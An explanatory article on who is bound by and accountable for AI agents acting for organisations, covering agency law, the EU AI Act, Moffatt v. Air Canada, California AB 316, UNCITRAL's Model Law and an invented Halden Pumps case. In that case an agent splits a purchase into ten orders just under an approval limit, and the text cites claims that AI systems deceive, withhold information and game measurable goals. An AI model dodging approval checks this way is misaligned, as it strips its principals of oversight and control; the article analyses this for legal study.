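# Accountability for AI agents that act for an organisation

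## What is different when an organisation, not a person, uses an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools and accounts. For example, a program that searches for hotels, compares prices, books a room and pays with a stored card is an agent, while a chatbot that only suggests a hotel is not. Accountability for an agent concerns who has to explain what it did and who bears the consequences. When a person uses an agent for private purposes, that is usually the person using it. When a company, public body or association uses one, it is harder to work out who is accountable, because an organisation acts through people and several of them may have had a part in what the agent did.

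### The basic terms

Most agents that organisations now use run on large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how these agents work in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, the result goes back to the model, and the model plans again. The study does not count a program without this loop as an agent. The loop matters for accountability because the person who starts the agent sets a goal and leaves the agent to choose the steps. For example, an office manager who types "restock the printer paper" has not chosen the supplier, the price or the number of orders.

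The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A traveller who tells an agent to book a flight is its principal, but when a nurse tells a hospital's agent to order surgical gloves, the principal is the hospital. Reid and colleagues also allow the principal to be a human or an organisation.

In law, a natural person is a human being. A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as holding rights and duties in its own name. A limited company, for example, can own a van, lease a warehouse and lose a lawsuit. Some organisations, such as many small clubs, are not legal persons, and the law then looks to their members or officers. An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person. According to Reid and colleagues, current legal doctrine traces harm back to a principal who bears obligations and against whom the injured party has recourse.

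Authority is the right to act for a principal, and it differs from the technical ability to act. An agent with the password to a company's bank account can move the whole balance, though it may have authority only to pay invoices under €500. This distinction is central to *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that works on digital identity. They argue that rules and professional norms keep people within their authority, while software needs explicit controls and, without them, acts up to the limit of what it can do. They also hold that an automated system cannot generate its own authority, so a person or an organisation has to grant it. A person may have authority through a role, a contract or a legal relationship such as parenthood, and an organisation through statute, agreement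 or the terms on which it operates. The draft may change, but this part of it is ordinary agency law.

Authority often reaches an agent through several grants. The sequence of grants from a principal to the agent that acts is called a delegation chain. Suppose a museum lets its shop manager order stock, and the manager lets an agent reorder postcards. This chain has two grants, and the museum is its root, meaning the first grantor. Under the rule of attenuation, each grant may narrow the authority but never widen it, so a manager who may spend €2,000 cannot let the agent spend €3,000. The museum is a legal person, but technical standards for delegation often assume that the root is a human being.

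In law, attribution means treating an act or state of mind as that of a particular person or organisation. When a bakery's driver signs for a delivery of flour, the law treats the bakery as having accepted it. Reid and colleagues use the word for working out which agents and principals caused an outcome. Legal and causal attribution can lead to different conclusions. Engineers may trace a bad order to a faulty price feed, but the law may still treat the order as the company's own.

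Accountability is the duty to explain an action and bear consequences for it. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate someone or be punished. A company that wrongly cancels an order may be liable to the supplier for damages. The purchasing manager who has to justify the cancellation to the directors and loses a bonus over it is accountable but does not owe the supplier anything.

### The traveller and the company

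When a traveller tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under €200, she authorises the booking, benefits from it, pays for it and, in so far as anyone does, supervises the agent. She is therefore the person who stands behind the booking, whichever of these functions one thinks should settle that question. If the agent books the wrong day, she and the software's supplier may dispute which of them bears the loss, but not who the user was.

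When a company uses an agent to buy machine parts, the four functions that one traveller held are split among several people and the company itself. A manager with purchasing powers grants the authority. The agent's supervisor may be the engineer who configured it, the buyer who uses it, or whoever reads the weekly spending report. The company benefits because its factory uses the parts, and it pays from an account that the finance department runs.

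Four roles need to be distinguished. The authorising role is the position whose holder may give an agent a certain authority, here the manager's position. The agent owner is the person the organisation names as answerable for the agent's purpose, configuration and limits. The invoker starts the agent on a particular task, and can be a person or an automated system, such as a schedule that runs every morning or a stock-control system that responds when a shelf runs low. The approver permits a particular action before the agent takes it. One employee can fill several of these roles, and in a small firm often does. In a large firm, a role may be left unfilled without anyone noticing.

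Most sizeable firms have different employees choose a supplier, place the order and confirm the delivery, because letting one person do all three makes fraud easy. An AI agent that performs all three tasks removes this separation, possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

The people involved also change while the agent runs. The traveller's booking is over in minutes, but an agent that keeps a factory in stock may run for years. In that time the manager who set its limits may take another post, the engineer may resign and the buyer may go on leave. Reid and colleagues mention that an agent strains current legal doctrine when it outlives its human principal or becomes detached from that person. A company avoids part of this problem, because it continues to exist when an employee leaves and its agent still has a principal. But the company may eventually have no one left who knows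 why the agent has its permissions.

The governance specialists in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted large organisations to record who is responsible for what, so that each problem has a clear owner who can fix it quickly. They feared that agents would go on giving themselves tasks with no human owner to switch them off. They also said that organisations find it hard to keep human oversight of every agent and every decision. These concerns do not show how often agents actually lose their owners.

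### Three separate questions

When an AI agent makes a booking for a company, there are three separate questions: who is bound by the booking, who permitted it and who has to account for it. Discussions of AI agents often treat these as one question, as one can for the traveller.

Contract law, agency law and the law of civil wrongs determine whether an organisation is liable to outsiders for what its AI agent does. This matters to a supplier the organisation refuses to pay, or to an injured customer considering a lawsuit. Courts have already held organisations to statements that their automated systems made to customers.

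An organisation's constitution, board resolutions, job descriptions and spending limits set out who inside it had the power to authorise the AI agent's act. Outsiders seldom see most of these documents.

When an AI agent acts for an organisation, the person inside the organisation who must answer for the act may be the one who authorised it. It may also be someone who authorised nothing, such as a manager whose job was oversight.

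Whether an organisation is bound by an act, who authorised it and who must explain it are separate questions, even when no AI is involved. If a shop assistant sells a coat at half price without permission, the shop may well have to honour the sale, although nobody with the power to allow the discount did so. The person who has to explain matters to the owner may be the manager, who left a new assistant alone with a till that accepts any price. A ruling that the shop must honour the sale would therefore not settle who inside it was at fault. Nor would the shop be released just because the assistant was found to have broken the rules.

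When an agent runs the till, the answers can differ in the same way. The owner could also ask the assistant what he believed he was allowed to do, and warn or dismiss him, but she loses these options with an agent. Warnings and dismissal mean nothing to software, so any accountability has to rest with the organisation and the people in it.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that took effect in stages from 2024, assigns duties according to a party's role in supplying or using a system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the two main roles. A provider is a natural or legal person, public authority or other body that builds an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one built, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the provider charges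 nothing. A deployer is any such person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity.

The traveller on holiday is therefore not a deployer. A freelance consultant who uses the same agent to book a flight to a client is a deployer, even though she is also a natural person. A company that uses a purchasing agent is a deployer, and the software firm that sells it the agent is the provider. A company that builds and uses its own agent is both provider and deployer.

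Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), having "authority" over a system, as this definition uses the word, means assuming responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. In a delegation chain, "authority" means the agent's right to act for someone else. A company can therefore have full authority over an agent, in the Commission's sense, even when the agent has exceeded the authority the company gave it.

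The Commission also says that when a legal person uses a system under its authority, employees who follow its procedures and act under its control are not deployers. The legal person remains the deployer if it brings in contractors to help operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility. The Commission gives the same reading in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, its answers to common questions about the duty to disclose AI use. But a company that commissions an advertising agency and has no control over how the agency uses AI is not a deployer of the agency's system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), a law firm's summary of later guidance. None of this guidance binds a court, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the Act means.

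The category of deployer thus identifies the organisation but not the people inside it. A newer duty that concerns agents directly has the same limit. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), providers must design agents that deal with people to disclose two things, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives as the agent's artificial nature and the person on whose behalf it acts. DLA Piper lists booking, negotiating contracts and making purchases among the tasks covered. An airline clerk dealing with a traveller's agent would learn the traveller's name, but a parts salesman dealing with a company's agent would learn the company's name without learning whether anyone there had the power to place the order.

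Parts of the Act still lie in the future. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It left the Act's general application date alone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. The law firm CMS gives the date for general-purpose models. As of December 2026 the schedule is this:

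| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, including provider and deployer; AI literacy; the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by content generators already on the market before August 2026 |
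| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I |

An agent that only buys parts would not normally count as high-risk, so the postponement matters little to the company in the comparison. The company is already a deployer, and since July 2026 its AI literacy duty has been to take measures that support the knowledge of its staff and of others who operate AI systems on its behalf.

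### The Halden Pumps example

Halden Pumps, an invented manufacturer, is the running example. Halden is a company and so a legal person. Its board lets the head of procurement approve purchases of up to €50,000, and she lets the company's buyers approve purchases of up to €5,000. Halden's rules forbid splitting a purchase into smaller orders to keep each one under a limit.

A buyer at Halden starts its purchasing agent. The agent places ten orders of €4,900 each with the same supplier, for a total of €49,000. No employee told it to divide the purchase. An outside sourcing firm's AI agent, not anyone at Halden, chose the supplier.

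Each of the ten orders is €100 below a buyer's approval limit. Together they total almost ten times that limit, which is €1,000 below the head of procurement's approval limit.

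## When an agent's act counts as the organisation's act

Halden's supplier has ten orders and expects €49,000. No one at Halden chose to place ten orders, so the supplier needs a legal reason for treating them as Halden's. Lawyers can argue this in two ways. The tool route treats an AI agent as equipment, and what people do with their equipment is their own act. The agency route extends the rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and sales staff, to software, so much depends on what authority the agent had. The two routes usually lead to the same result, but they can differ when an agent does something the organisation had forbidden, as Halden had forbidden splitting purchases.

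### The tool route

In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking*, an English court held that a driver who takes a ticket from a machine at the entrance to a car park makes a contract with the car park's owner. An American court had reached a similar conclusion in 1933 about a device that released gas when a customer put in a coin. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) uses such cases to argue that existing law can deal with software that makes contracts. Under this account, the owner acts through the machine, and nobody acts on the owner's behalf.

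The same idea appears in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American judge-made law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. According to one of its comments, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are "[a]t present" only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", or tools. In an illustration to the comment, a man has trained his dog to fetch beer from a local shop and pays later. If the dog makes the trip one day without any instruction, the purchase is still the man's and he owes the money, even though the dog cannot be his agent, since only a person can be one.

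The drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute for American states, justified this rule on the ground that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. They added that courts might take another view if programs came to learn from experience and write their own instructions. Seng and Tan thought in 2021 that this was still far off, because every artificial agent worked within limits that people had set. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers it outdated to describe AI as a machine that simply follows its programming, and cites evidence that AI systems can already deceive people and withhold information.

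Kolt's description fits current agents better, but the law can treat an agent as a tool without relying on the drafters' reason. If a dog fetches beer from a shop for its owner, the owner still pays, even though the dog has a will of its own. The owner set up the arrangement and benefits from it, and the shop has no one else to bill. The same reasons apply to a company that uses a purchasing agent, however freely the agent chooses its steps.

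The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the most detailed version of the tool route, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024. A model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators and judges. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without a natural person having to review or intervene. Under Article 5, a contract that such a system forms is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.

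Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". No one can avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The article leaves liability to other law. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. It lists factors that can help identify the user: who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who gained from the action, the type of contract and what is usual in the trade. The user need not have known about the individual steps the system took.

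When a buyer at Halden starts the purchasing agent, either the buyer or Halden could be its user, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a lone trader. Most of the factors in UNCITRAL's guide point to Halden, which deployed the agent and needs the parts, while the buyer did little more than start it. A court might still regard the buyer as the user. The guide allows for this, since it recognises that the user may be acting on behalf of someone else and leaves the law of agency in place. Because the buyer is a person who agreed to work for Halden, ordinary agency law would then decide whether the buyer's orders bind the company, without any analogy to software. Under the tool route, the software's act can therefore count as the company's either directly or through the employee. If it does so through the employee, the limits on that employee's authority also matter.

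### The agency route

Under the Restatement's definition, agency arises when one person (the principal) shows another (the agent) that the agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first. No AI agent fits this definition, because software is not a person and cannot consent. A court would therefore have to apply agency rules by analogy, as if the software were a person. Four of those rules matter most to organisations.

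Actual authority is the authority that the principal has really given. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit wrote in June 2026 that a user could give it to an AI agent expressly, through a command, a setting or a permission switch, or might give it by implication, by repeatedly letting the agent do a certain kind of task without stepping in. Actual authority also covers steps necessary or incidental to the principal's aim, and a human agent has to read instructions as a reasonable person would. Kolt shows how much this leaves open with the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not name the platform, the customers or the kinds of transaction, so the agent has to use discretion, and someone may later have to decide whether it did so reasonably.

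An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, even if it has none. If Halden has paid without complaint for forty orders from its purchasing system, a supplier has good reason to think that the forty-first is authorised. The agent's assurances alone would not be enough, since the belief has to rest on something Halden said or did.

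A principal can ratify an unauthorised act after the event. If it learns of the act and knowingly accepts the benefits, it may have to treat the act as authorised from the start. For example, a company that discovers an unauthorised order for parts and then fits them into its pumps has probably ratified the order.

Under the common law, an employer must pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. If a delivery driver ignores a rule against reversing without a helper and knocks down a customer's wall, the employer pays for the wall. By analogy, a company would pay for harm that its AI agent caused while doing the company's work. This analogy is weaker than the one for contracts, because the employer's liability normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, and it is hard to say what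 it would mean for software to be careless.

Kolt draws on two further rules, which make a principal liable for wrongs it authorised or ratified, and for its own negligence in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. The negligence rule looks more useful for AI, because it concerns what the organisation's own people did and needs no legal fiction about the software. But it covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether that limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

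### Whether software can stand in for a human agent

Kolt uses agency law only to understand the problems of AI agents, and he says he is not examining its direct legal application to them. He reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent at common law. But he questions how firmly the Restatement's comment settles the matter, because its words "at present" leave room for a different rule and it cites only one article in support, omitting earlier scholars who disagreed.

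Scholars disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI systems. Matthew Scherer, one of those Kolt cites, argues that agency law already allows for agents who have intelligence and discretion and who sometimes act against instructions. Shawn Bayern thinks that applying it would needlessly complicate how the law responds to unexpected action by algorithms. Kolt mentions a possible compromise in which agency is a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy.

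*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the longest account of the objection from consent and loyalty. It first notes that AI systems are not legal actors, so they cannot form agreements, hold property or lose a licence. It then argues that they could not serve as legal agents even with legal personhood, because an agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal. But the firm that trains a model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all steer what it does. When a developer's safety instruction conflicts with a user's request, the developer's instruction prevails. The threat of losing income or reputation keeps human agents loyal, but it cannot do the same for software.

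Seng and Tan add that a human agent who exceeds their authority breaches an implied promise to the outsider that the authority existed, and the outsider can sue the agent for the loss. They note that software cannot make such a promise, and no one could enforce one against a program.

These objections are good reasons to deny that an AI agent is literally an agent in law, but weaker reasons to deny that an organisation has to stand by what its AI agent does. Consent and loyalty mainly govern what the agent owes its principal, whereas the supplier wants to know what the principal owes outsiders. Apparent authority in particular rests on the principal's conduct and the outsider's reasonable belief, and neither depends on whether the software agreed to anything.

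Agency law could also protect the organisation too well. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, points out that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. AI raises its hardest questions in those cases, when a system acts outside its user's control. Matthew Oliver warns that if liability depended on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their programs. Seng and Tan's point about the agent's promise adds to the problem, because an outsider who cannot hold the principal to a human agent's unauthorised deal can at least sue the agent, but with software there would be no one left to sue. A company that used the limits of agency law in its favour would get their protection without the agent's liability that normally accompanies them. That is a good reason to start from the tool route and use apparent authority and ratification only to supplement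 it.

### A chatbot's mistake at Air Canada

The best-known decision on an organisation's responsibility for what its AI tells people is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, looked on Air Canada's website for a reduced bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but its answer linked to a page saying that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price, applied for the difference six days after the first booking and did not get it. An Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

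Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have found the correct page, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

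Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

Rivers followed the tool route by treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own. He did not ask whether the chatbot had authority or had been careless. He found Air Canada careless for letting an inaccurate chatbot answer customers. Frankfurt Kurnit concludes from the case that companies will not be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they chose to deploy, but the decision is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. As Business Law Today, a legal magazine, points out, it did not come from a court. The tribunal is meant to resolve disputes quickly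 and informally, Rivers decided on written material without an oral hearing, and other judges do not have to follow him. Air Canada, represented by an employee, did not explain its main argument or produce the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot also only gave information and did not buy or sign anything, so the decision does not directly cover agents that place orders.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

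Defendants in California can no longer use the argument that Rivers found remarkable. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added a section to the state's Civil Code that applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm. Under the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with any level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. This definition plainly covers AI agents.

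The bill addresses a concern about how to assign fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was pending, notes that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee. Courts may then struggle to apply liability rules that depend on foreseeability and blame.

AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still raise other defences, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and can still show that another person or entity was partly at fault. Suppose a landlord's AI agent switches off the heating in a block of flats and a tenant's pipes burst. The landlord cannot defend itself by saying the agent did it on its own. It can argue that a power cut caused the damage, that no one could have foreseen the agent's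 action, or that a contractor had fitted the pipes badly. Claiming that the agent acted on its own is close to claiming that no one could have foreseen what it did, so lawyers will probably switch from the first argument to the second. They will not be able to assign a share of the fault to the software, because the law refers to the fault of a person or entity, and an AI system is neither.

The bill fits claims for harm more naturally than claims for the price of goods. For contracts, the closest counterpart is Article 10 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, under which a party does not escape the consequences of breaking a rule of law solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. The guide extends this to failure to perform a contract.

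### The argument, premise by premise

These texts are enough to set out the full argument that an agent's order binds the organisation. For Halden, it runs as follows.

1. Only a natural or legal person can make a contract, and an AI agent is neither.
2. If an order that an AI agent places has legal effect, it must therefore be some person's order.
3. It is the order of the person who uses the agent for that purpose.
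4. Halden uses its purchasing agent to buy machine parts.
5. An order that is Halden's own binds Halden unless a rule of law releases it.
6. No rule of law releases Halden from these orders.

If all six are true, Halden owes the supplier €49,000.

Few lawyers would dispute the first two premises under current law. Treating the order as nobody's, so that no contract exists, is consistent with both premises, but it would let any company treat its agent's orders as binding when they turned out well and as nobody's when they turned out badly. The supplier would then carry a risk that only the company can reduce. Article 5 of the Model Law rules out the simplest version of this position, in which the contract fails because no human reviewed it.

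The third premise is open to dispute when an agent exceeds its instructions. The more natural reading of "for that purpose" refers to the general kind of task, which here is buying parts. Halden could argue for a narrower purpose, saying that it used the agent to buy parts within its rules and never to split purchases. But a purpose can be described as narrowly as one likes. If "for that purpose" meant "for exactly what the user wanted", no mistaken act would ever be the user's, and the rule would attribute only the acts that no one disputes. Article 7 rules out this narrow reading, because an unexpected outcome is not enough to defeat attribution.

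Suppose the agent orders 300 wheelbarrows from a garden centre. The order has nothing to do with pumps, and no one at Halden would have expected it. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces. Its discussion of unexpected actions covers those that result from programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. The wheelbarrows would therefore count as Halden's order at first, and the company would have to find a rule that released it.

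The argument therefore depends on the last two premises. Contract law has several such rules, among them the law of mistake. In a Singapore case that Seng and Tan describe, customers bought laser printers at very low prices from a website that confirmed the orders automatically within minutes. The court held that the contracts had come into existence even though no person supervised the software, and then set them aside because of the seller's mistake.

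The Model Law offers a more specific rule in Article 8, which is optional, so a country can enact the rest without it. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, the first condition is judged objectively, as of the time of the action. During the drafting, participants described an action as unexpected if the user, knowing of it from the outset, would not have made the contract or would have done so only on fundamentally different terms. The garden centre might well lose under this rule if it knew that its customer made pumps.

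### Halden's ten orders

On the tool route, Halden used the agent to buy parts, so all ten orders, worth €49,000 in total, are Halden's own. This is true even though the buyer did not read them before they went out. Where no version of Article 8 is in force, Halden would have to rely on general rules such as mistake.

With Article 8 in force, the supplier's knowledge matters only if Halden could not reasonably have expected the orders, which may be hard to show. Suppose Halden told the agent to obtain a large quantity of parts and limited each order to €5,000, but set no limit on the total. Ten orders of €4,900 are then an obvious way to follow the instructions. Kolt describes a general tendency of capable AI systems to achieve easily measured goals at the expense of goals that are harder to measure. The purpose of the ban on splitting, that a senior person should look at large purchases,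 is harder to measure than a limit per order. A court could find that Halden ought to have expected the split, and Article 8 would then not help Halden even against a supplier who knew that Halden had not intended it.

If Halden had built in a check against splitting and the agent had got round it in some surprising way, the company would meet the first condition, and the outcome would then depend on what the supplier knew. Ten orders of €4,900 in quick succession look odd, but there are innocent explanations, such as separate delivery dates or budgets, so a supplier who saw only the pattern might not have realised that anything was wrong. A supplier who had received Halden's purchasing rules would find it hard to claim ignorance, and one who had suggested the split would find it harder still. If the supplier's own software had accepted the orders, there would also be the question of whose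 knowledge counts.

Under agency law, the first question is whether the agent had actual authority. If its instructions contained the €5,000 limit but not the ban on splitting, each order was arguably within its authority, although a reasonable human buyer would probably have seen that the limit was there to stop large purchases without approval. If the instructions contained the ban, the agent had no authority to divide up the purchase. Halden might still owe the money through apparent authority, because the orders came from its usual system in its name, in amounts that would not surprise a supplier of machine parts. But a supplier who knew about the ban could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to get round it.

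Halden could still become bound by the orders if it ratifies them. The head of procurement can approve purchases of up to €50,000, so she could have approved the €49,000 in advance and presumably can accept it afterwards. If she learns the facts and lets the factory use the parts, Halden will have trouble denying that the orders bind it. It has a better case if she promptly rejects the orders and returns the parts.

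| Situation | Tool route, with Article 8 in force | Agency route |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier had no reason to know that anything was wrong | Halden owes €49,000 | Halden owes €49,000, through apparent authority |
| The supplier knew of the ban on splitting, but Halden should have expected the split | Article 8 does not release Halden, though other rules might | No apparent authority, so Halden owes only for what it actually authorised |
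| The supplier knew of the ban, and Halden could not have expected the split | The supplier cannot rely on the orders | No apparent authority, so Halden owes only for what it actually authorised |
| Halden learned the facts and used the parts | Halden has to pay, at least for what it used | Halden has ratified the orders it accepted |

The routes give different results in the second row. It would be strange if a supplier who knew that the orders broke Halden's rules could collect the full price merely because Halden had been careless with its settings. A court following the tool route could avoid this in two ways. It could treat the agent as the buyer's tool, so that a supplier who knew the limits of the buyer's authority could not rely on orders outside them. Or it could take the supplier's knowledge into account through the law of mistake or the duty of good faith, since Article 8 leaves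 other rules of law in place.

The outcome may also depend on whether a court treats the ten orders as one transaction. The first order, for €4,900, was within the buyer's limit on its own, and the supplier could argue that it stands whatever happens to the other nine, which total €44,100. Halden could reply that the first order was already part of one large purchase. The answer depends on facts such as whether the orders arrived together and covered parts for the same job.

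### Internal limits and outsiders

The first row of the table is the realistic case for most suppliers. A supplier has no duty to ask for a customer's spending limits before accepting a routine order, so the ban on splitting does not by itself reduce what Halden owes. Air Canada had published its correct policy on its website, one click away from the chatbot's answer, and still lost to a grieving traveller who had relied on the chatbot. A commercial supplier might have to be more careful than that traveller, but it can hardly be bound by an internal rule it has never seen.

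A company that wants the limits on its agent's authority to bind outsiders has to tell them about those limits. The simplest way is to notify its suppliers in writing that any purchase above €5,000 needs a named person's approval, and that splitting an order does not avoid this requirement. A supplier that had received this notice would find it harder to rely on apparent authority, and would have trouble claiming under Article 8 that it had not known about the limit.

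The parties can also settle the matter by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides clauses for this, drafted with UNCITRAL's collaboration. It is a working draft of May 2026 that the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. Under its basic term, the party that uses an automated system bears the legal effects of what the system does. The parties can add an exception for "unexpected outcomes" and choose how to define that phrase. One definition covers any action outside the parameters or purposes in the contract, another covers what the parties could not reasonably expect given the system and its purposes, and a third covers any departure from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract.

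The third definition would favour Halden. If the company had set its agent to refuse split purchases and the agent had placed ten orders anyway, the orders would be unexpected outcomes, and Halden could escape them even though the supplier had seen nothing wrong. Some versions of the exception require Halden to notify the supplier promptly, and in one version a late notice leaves it bound. But the draft also has each party promise that its system's settings match the parameters stated in the contract, so if the contract ruled out split purchases and Halden had forgotten to build that into its agent, Halden would be in breach.

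## Fault and knowledge when no employee chose the act

Halden's supplier can collect its €49,000 without proving what anyone at Halden was thinking. Many other legal claims require proof of fault. Fraud requires dishonesty, most hacking laws punish deliberate break-ins, and a negligence claim requires a lack of care. Someone who brings such a claim against an organisation can't rely only on the rule that its agent's act is its own act. They must also show that the organisation was careless or had the required state of mind, even though it has no mind except those of its people.

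Lawyers distinguish several levels of fault. A person who intends a result is trying to bring it about, and a person who knows a fact is aware of it. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A negligent person takes less care than a reasonable person would in the same position, and may not have noticed the risk. Under strict liability, the defendant is legally responsible for the harm however careful it was.

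A European rule on splitting purchases shows how much depends on the level of fault that lawmakers require. Article 5 of the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement bars public bodies from choosing a method of valuing a purchase with the intention of avoiding the directive's tendering rules. It also bars them from dividing a purchase if this has the effect of avoiding those rules, unless there are objective reasons for it. Suppose a public hospital's AI purchasing agent divides a large order for surgical gloves into small ones. A rule that required intention would not apply, because nobody at the hospital intended to avoid a tender. But the split had that effect, so the hospital has broken the directive. Laws against fraud and hacking seldom let a claimant rely on effect alone.

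### Whose mind counts as the company's

English courts long treated only the state of mind of a company's most senior people as the company's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a customer paid the full price for washing powder that a poster offered at a discount. An assistant had put out ordinary packs and the shop's manager had not checked. Tesco had a defence under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 if the offence was due to "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided that the shop manager was another person and quashed Tesco's conviction. It held that only the people who direct a company, such as its board and managing director, were its "directing mind", whose state of mind counted as the company's.

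This test favours large companies, whose directors are far removed from daily operations. The owner of a two-person firm usually makes the decisions that matter, so a prosecutor can easily identify the firm's directing mind. An AI agent would give even that firm some of the protection Tesco had, because an owner who sets a goal and leaves the rest to the agent may have made none of the decisions that caused the harm.

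The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from New Zealand, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Two investment managers at Meridian had secretly used its funds to buy 49% of a listed company. New Zealand law required an investor to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew, or ought to have known, that it held one. Meridian's board did not know about the purchase. Lord Hoffmann held that a court must ask whose act or knowledge the particular statute was meant to count as the company's. In this case, it was that of the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority. Otherwise, a board could avoid the duty to disclose by paying little attention.

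Under that reasoning, a court could look past Halden's board to the person in charge of its purchasing agent, probably the agent owner. This would be sensible, but it would help a claimant only if the agent owner knew something relevant. Meridian's managers had bought the shares themselves. If an agent had bought them, the court would have found nobody with actual knowledge, and the case would have depended on the words "ought to have known".

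American courts have sometimes attributed the combined knowledge of several employees to their company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on each of 31 occasions, each time by handing the teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The federal appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide work among their employees and could otherwise divide knowledge in the same way.

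The customer's small cheques resemble Halden's small orders. Suppose the buyer knew that the factory needed €49,000 worth of parts, an accounts clerk saw ten invoices for €4,900 each, and the head of procurement knew the rule against splitting purchases. Under the test applied to the bank, Halden knew that its purchase had been split, but only after the invoices arrived. That knowledge would matter to whether Halden ratified the orders. It would not show that Halden knew of the split when the agent placed them.

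Pooling employees' knowledge also does not easily establish an intention that no employee had. In the bank's case, the appeals court relied on separate evidence that the bank had acted wilfully. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in a case against the contractor Science Applications International, refused to let a jury combine what different employees innocently knew into the knowledge needed to prove a false claim on the government.

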